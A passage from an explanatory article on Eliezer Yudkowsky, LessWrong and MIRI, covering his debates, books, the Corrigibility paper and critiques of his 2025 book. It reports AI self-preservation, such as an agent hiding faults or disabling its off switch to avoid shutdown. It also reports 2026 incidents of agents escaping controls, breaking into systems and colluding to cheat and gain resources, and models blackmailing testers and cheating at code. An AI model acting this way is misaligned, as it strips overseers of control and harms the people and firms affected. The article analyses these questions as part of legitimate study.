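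Neither persuaded the other. They debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to Dai and Crowley's wiki entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, sided with Hanson on Econlib, agreeing that if superintelligence arrived, it would do so gradually and in many places. But he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

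Later assessments of the debate differ. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program had taught itself the board game Go without studying human games, and within three days it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson replied that Go was one narrow task and that their debate had been about general ability. By 2021 Yudkowsky was saying that events had gone further against Hanson than he himself had predicted. Garfinkel disagreed in his 2022 post. He thought that Yudkowsky had taken extreme positions in the debate without good justification, and that AI progress over the following decade had counted against Yudkowsky's main predictions.

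As of 2026, Hanson looks right about how AI would develop. It has improved through a long series of useful, mostly expensive models, with several companies staying close behind one another, whereas Yudkowsky had imagined a small team working in a basement until it had the crucial insight. Yudkowsky was closer about the technology. Hanson had expected "emulations", detailed computer copies of human brains, to come first, and AI to need a great deal of hand-built knowledge. Instead, general learning methods absorbed the knowledge from data. That result is mixed, because the data was largely human writing, the sort of shared resource that Hanson thought would matter. Yudkowsky's central claim is still open, because it concerns what happens when AI does most of the work of improving AI, a stage that laboratories have only begun to reach.

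### The fiction and the two books

Yudkowsky's most widely read work on rationality is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a piece of fan fiction over 600,000 words long that he published online in chapters from February 2010 to March 2015. In it, an Oxford scientist raises Harry, who starts running experiments on magic when he gets to Hogwarts. He and Hermione test whether a spell still works if the caster has been misinformed about it, and Harry's favourite theory fails almost at once. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that science is a way of thinking that anyone can use on anything, including magic. Harry also suffers for his overconfidence, a part of the lesson that fans and critics both tend to forget. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through the story.

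*Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which MIRI published in 2015, collects more than 300 of the blog posts in a sensible reading order. The zombies are imaginary beings from philosophy, physically identical to people but without consciousness. Some philosophers think that if such beings are even possible, consciousness must be something beyond physics. Yudkowsky objected that a zombie philosopher would write the same papers about consciousness as a real one, for reasons that had nothing to do with being conscious, which he found absurd. The book was mainly useful to people who already knew LessWrong and had got lost in its archive, since a newcomer had to be willing to read a very long book.

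In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) Yudkowsky asked when a person can reasonably expect to know better than the experts. He thought it was almost never possible to predict the price of a well-known share, because anyone who spotted an error could make money by correcting it. Many institutions have no such mechanism. The people who make the decisions may not bear the costs, the people who know the facts may be unable to prove them to the people in charge, or everyone may be stuck in a bad system that nobody can leave on their own. One of his examples was a nutritional formula for infants who could not digest food. American hospitals kept using a version that damaged the infants' livers, years after doctors had evidence for a better one.

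He also cited the Bank of Japan, which he believed had kept money too tight for years at enormous cost. He took this view from economists who disagreed with the bank, having judged that they had the better argument, and he credited the bank's change of policy in 2013 with reviving growth. That success was less clear than he suggested, because the economy grew by only a little over 1% a year over the next five years. The weak example doesn't refute his general argument, but it shows how easily someone can overrate a victory over the experts. The book had a narrower audience than the fan fiction. Yudkowsky released it chapter by chapter as the rebuilt LessWrong opened, so its first readers were largely people who already shared his outlook.

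### Criticism of the community

The most common complaint about LessWrong is that it is insular. It has its own jargon and a canon written mostly by Yudkowsky, and its members are demographically similar. In a 2023 survey of 558 users, three quarters were cisgender men and 79% were non-Hispanic white. The site's software may have made it more insular. Yudkowsky explained in *About Less Wrong* (2009) that the site hid comments whose score fell to minus three and let users with more points cast more downvotes. He wanted to keep out bad arguments, but these rules also let established members hide good arguments they disliked.

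Caplan raised a related worry on Econlib, joking that people at Overcoming Bias meetups probably enjoyed looking down on everyone who was still biased. But he defended the meetups because social pressure can work against bias as well as for it. Among his own colleagues, anyone who made a bold claim had to bet on it, change their mind, or lose respect. This is a good reply where people do bet, but it doesn't help much with a claim like Yudkowsky's about superintelligence, since nobody could collect on a bet if he were right.

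Some critics have gone further and linked the site to extremists. It attracted a few neoreactionaries, who reject democracy, and a former commenter founded the Zizians, a fringe group that police later linked to several killings. Neither group represents the readership. Only 28 of 3,060 people in a 2016 survey called themselves neoreactionary, and Yudkowsky has strongly rejected the movement. LessWrong and its meetups banned the Zizians.

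Yudkowsky's handling of "Roko's basilisk" damaged LessWrong's reputation. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might torture simulated copies of people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for five years because he thought spreading such ideas could harm readers. The ban made the idea famous and led many outsiders to assume, wrongly, that most rationalists believed it.

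The other main criticism is that Yudkowsky is an outsider who is too sure of himself. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan compared him to a distinguished geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus, as another example of a smart person with preposterous beliefs. The comparison expresses disbelief more than it makes an argument. The essays on quantum mechanics in the Sequences give critics a stronger case. Yudkowsky, who has no training in physics, argued that the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, is clearly correct. He also used physicists' failure to agree as evidence that ordinary scientific practice is not enough.

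His general reply, in *Inadequate Equilibria*, is that experts are sometimes wrong for reasons an outsider can identify, and that a person who always defers to them will never notice. He also warned readers to expect few such cases and to check their judgement by betting and making predictions. His confidence in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics is hard to defend by that standard. The interpretation has serious supporters and may be true, but he did not identify an incentive strong enough to explain why so many physicists would miss an obvious answer. His case against AI researchers is better, because they have careers and money at stake in building the technology he thinks they should fear.

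## MIRI, from technical research to public advocacy, since 2013

### The new name

By the end of 2012 the blog had brought in readers and donors, and the institute was giving up everything except research. It had passed its rationality training to a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality. In December it sold the Singularity Summit, its name and its web domain to Singularity University, which runs courses on new technology. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January and explained that the institute had agreed to the change so that people would not confuse the two organisations. The institute chose a very general name because researchers had warned that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or partisan one.

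These changes partly addressed Karnofsky's complaint about how the staff spent their time. They also let Yudkowsky return to the mathematics he had put off in order to write.

### The mathematical research

The new programme began with a week-long workshop in November 2012. According to MIRI (2013), the four participants were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. With Patrick LaVictoire and Benja Fallenstein, they later wrote "Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem" (2014), which shows how two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate, even when each would gain by cheating, if each cooperates once it finds a proof that the other will. In decision theory, Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including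 in another party's prediction of the agent.

"Corrigibility" (2015) is closer to his earlier work. He wrote it with Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who became MIRI's executive director that June. Soares was the primary author, according to MIRI's *Our Team*, but Yudkowsky had raised the subject in 2001 with his example of an AI that refuses to let its programmers delete one of its three goals. An AI is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist.

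The paper reduces this to the simplest case, an off switch. Suppose an agent values carrying on with its work at 10 and being shut down at *s*, and that people will press the switch with probability *p*. Its expected value is

10 × (1 − p) + s × p

If shutdown is worth 0, the expected value is 10 − 10p, and the agent does better the less likely the press is. Cutting the chance from 50% to 10%, by hiding a fault or disabling the switch, raises its expected value from 5 to 9, so it would give up as much as 4 to do so. If shutdown is made more attractive, with a value of 20, the expected value becomes 10 + 10p, and the agent does better the more likely the press is. It might then press the switch itself or frighten people into pressing it.

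Armstrong had suggested making the two outcomes equal, by compensating the agent on shutdown for whatever it would have gained by continuing. The expected value is then 10 whatever *p* is, and both motives disappear. Soares and his colleagues found that other faults remain:

- The agent has no reason to keep the switch working. If maintenance costs 0.1, it gets 9.9 with a working switch and 10 with a broken one, so it lets the switch break.
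- It has no reason to give the switch to any new AI that it builds.
- It plans as though nobody will ever press the switch. An AI running a chemical plant would spend nothing on preparing for a safe stop, because the compensation makes up for any loss that a bad stop causes.

They reported that no proposal met all their requirements. This modest result countered a common assumption that an off switch is easy to add at the end. It applies less directly to current AI because the agent in the paper has an explicit table of values, while companies train today's models by adjusting billions of numbers, none of which can simply be set to give an outcome a chosen value.

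In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped to avoid the difficulty by making the AI uncertain about its goals. He later argued that this only postpones the problem. Once such an AI has learned everything it can from its programmers, it has no further reason to defer to them, and if it has learned the wrong thing, it will resist being changed.

MIRI began a new line of research in 2017 and from 2018 kept most of its results private. At the end of 2020 it announced that the research had made too little progress and that the institute was looking for another approach. The secrecy makes the failure hard for outsiders to judge, but after eight years spent mainly on technical research, MIRI had no design for a safe AI.

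### "Death with dignity" and the Time article

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend, or even try very hard to. He argued that people should therefore stop expecting to survive and aim to improve the odds.

Yudkowsky proposed measuring dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that each doubling of the odds counts as one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000 earns one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%. On this scale, work done when survival is very unlikely can be worth as much as work done when the odds are even, which gives people something to aim at when they expect to lose. He also wanted to discourage desperate schemes. He thought that people who can't bear to lose tend to assume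 whatever would make their plan succeed, and that some then talk themselves into doing something unethical.

The date let readers treat the post as a joke, and Yudkowsky was evasive when he himself raised the question of whether it was one. But the gloom was real. Soares wrote in 2023 that morale at MIRI had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths.

In June 2022 Yudkowsky set out his reasons in "AGI Ruin", a list of more than forty points. Christiano, who had since led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, agreed with much of it. But he objected that Yudkowsky conflated two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that matters, and that they can learn nothing useful from failures before then. The first can be true without the second, and critics of the 2025 book later made the same point.

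The release of ChatGPT that November gave Yudkowsky a much larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it. He wrote in Time that he respected those who had, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

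He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down big computer clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. In his view, they should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent a large training run.

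That sentence drew most of the attention, and a reporter raised the article at a White House briefing. He was describing how states would enforce an agreement, and he meant that they should use force even against a country that had never signed it. Some readers thought he was calling for violence by anyone worried about AI. In 1999 he had wanted Singularitarians to evade laws against AI by moving abroad, so he knew why a ban would have to be worldwide.

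### The change of strategy

MIRI reorganised during 2023. Malo Bourgon, who had long handled its daily business, became chief executive in June, and Soares became president. Yudkowsky became chair of the board, to reflect what MIRI called the "de facto reality" that his views strongly influenced its strategy. The three men disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each a budget to fund his own choices.

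In January 2024 Bourgon announced that MIRI now prioritized policy and public communication over research. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so it would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until researchers understood such systems far better and could keep them out of careless or malicious hands.

For Yudkowsky, this followed from the rule he had adopted in 2002, never to proceed without positively knowing that an AI was safe. A treaty would also partly answer Legg's objection to that rule, because it would bind careless teams as well as careful ones. Two decades of writing about AI had given Yudkowsky no special expertise on the political question of whether governments could agree on a treaty or enforce it.

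### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The campaign's main product, the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published on 16 September 2025, became a New York Times bestseller. Yudkowsky had expected the title to put some people off. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening," he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Engineers grow modern AI instead of designing it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, without knowing what those numbers represent. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to pursue goals, in the sense that a chess program pursues a win. Those goals may differ from the ones its makers intended, as Yudkowsky had already argued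 from human evolution in the Sequences. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people and would need the resources they live on. It would win any conflict with them because it could think faster, copy itself and find technologies that humans had not imagined.

The remedy Yudkowsky and Soares propose is again the treaty, now in more detail. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They are much less definite about dates, having learned from the forecasts of 1999. In *The Problem*, an essay Yudkowsky co-wrote for MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) do not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

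### Work in 2026

On 4 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video of his trip to Silicon Valley, where he had asked AI experts, including Yudkowsky, whether humanity was in danger. Yudkowsky also appears in *The AI Doc*, a documentary that opened in cinemas later that month and reached streaming services in April.

Meanwhile, MIRI was looking for readers who did not yet care about extinction. Its *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI hopes its readers will then be more willing to hear about the long-term danger. Yudkowsky had tried a similarly indirect approach with LessWrong, but a news service takes much less effort to read than the Sequences and should reach more people.

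On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and Soares, with Duncan Sabien, reviewed how their argument had aged. They pointed to the hacking ability that Anthropic found in its Mythos model by March, and to AI agents that began escaping OpenAI's controls in May and were breaking into other companies' systems by July. They complained that OpenAI did not give a reasonably open account until the end of July, and that later investigations showed the incident was worse than the company had first implied. They wrote that groups of agents had cooperated to cheat on tasks and to obtain resources and internet access.

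These events support part of the book's argument. The agents pursued success in ways their makers had not wanted, and the makers were slow to notice or admit it. But people regained control, and the agents were far short of superintelligence, so the incident can't show what would happen with a system that people could not stop.

That autumn MIRI published a policy post by its researcher Aaron Scher, which Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon endorsed on the institute's behalf. In October Soares told Gioino (2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*) that he had stopped saving for retirement. He put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at above 50%.

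MIRI's *Team* page gives Yudkowsky's title as "Co-Founder", which leaves his formal position rather vague. He was a senior research fellow for years, and writers still often call him a research fellow. The page lists him in the leadership with Soares, the president, and Bourgon, the chief executive. He also sits on the board, though the page does not list him as chair. Of the 21 staff listed below the leadership, ten work on writing, media or outreach, and four work on technical governance, which deals with how an agreement on AI could work. Four others have research titles.

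### Two criticisms of the book

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, has an obvious interest in the book being wrong, but its founders raised a serious objection in an essay that the LessWrong user S.K. reposted with replies. They argued that nobody can test the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares make their case largely through parables, and they say that good behaviour by chatbots tells us little because companies trained them to sound friendly. Mechanize compared this to suspecting, without specific evidence, that a colleague who brings in homemade biscuits is planning to poison the office.

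The comparison is not quite fair, because the chatbot was rewarded for months for seeming kind and corrected whenever it did not, while the colleague was not. One would expect a chatbot trained this way to behave in a friendly way whether or not it had friendly goals. Mechanize is right, however, that evidence that fits either theory does not support Yudkowsky's, and he needs some other observation that could count against it.

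In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares gave six kinds of examples, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming or encouraged users' delusions. They said their theory of "alien drives" predicted such behavior. Mechanize replied that blackmail and cheating are typical human behavior, and that models rarely do either. S.K. answered with stranger examples, such as a version of ChatGPT that kept bringing up spirals, and pointed out that no existing model could take over the world, so the fact that none has tried proves little.

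An AI with ordinary human vices and superhuman power would be dangerous enough, so neither side gains much from arguing over whether bad behaviour is human or alien. The agents that escaped in 2026 are a better test. Mechanize had written that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that is still true. But Yudkowsky's theory also implies that systems trained to succeed at long tasks will seek resources and get round restrictions, and some of them did. That part of the theory can be tested, but nobody could safely test the final step, from a misbehaving AI to human extinction.

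Mechanize also attacked the comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can adjust only genes, which hold a tiny part of what a brain comes to know, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They thought a child's upbringing was a closer match, because children raised to think something is immoral usually grow up believing it. S.K. objected that people often break the rules they were raised with. This is a good objection to trusting a superintelligence that has a humanlike conscience, but Mechanize has a point that training gives engineers far finer control than evolution had.

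The other critic, Kraus (2025), accepted more of the argument. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, Kraus asked how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds one.

Kraus noted that engineers can stop training, test the system and change it, and might use AI to help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus found this too sweeping, because an AI might be useful well before it was dangerous. He also suggested that other AIs could watch for signs of plotting, and that billions of people and AI agents might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those AIs on humanity's side either, and that the AIs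 might cooperate with one another and leave humans out.

Kraus's last question leads back to the debate with Hanson. If AI improves gradually, people can make each generation safe before building the next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to test safely is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone, much as a spacecraft faces different conditions near Mars than in tests on Earth. They are right that even gradual progress must at some point produce the first AI that could kill everyone. But if progress is gradual, that AI will closely resemble the one before it, so methods that worked on its predecessor have a better chance of working on it too. The book does not show that this chance is negligible.

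Kraus also doubted that society would fail to react as disaster approached, as it does in the book's long story about an AI called Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity is bad at responding to shocks. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. By the autumn, more than a thousand AI employees and several heads of AI companies had called for a possible slowdown, showing much more alarm than anyone does in the story. But they did so only after agents had escaped, and the companies were still building more capable systems.

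Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Kraus called that premature, and the open questions make so high a figure very hard to defend. They weaken the case for caution less, as Kraus accepted, because even a small chance of extinction would be too high.
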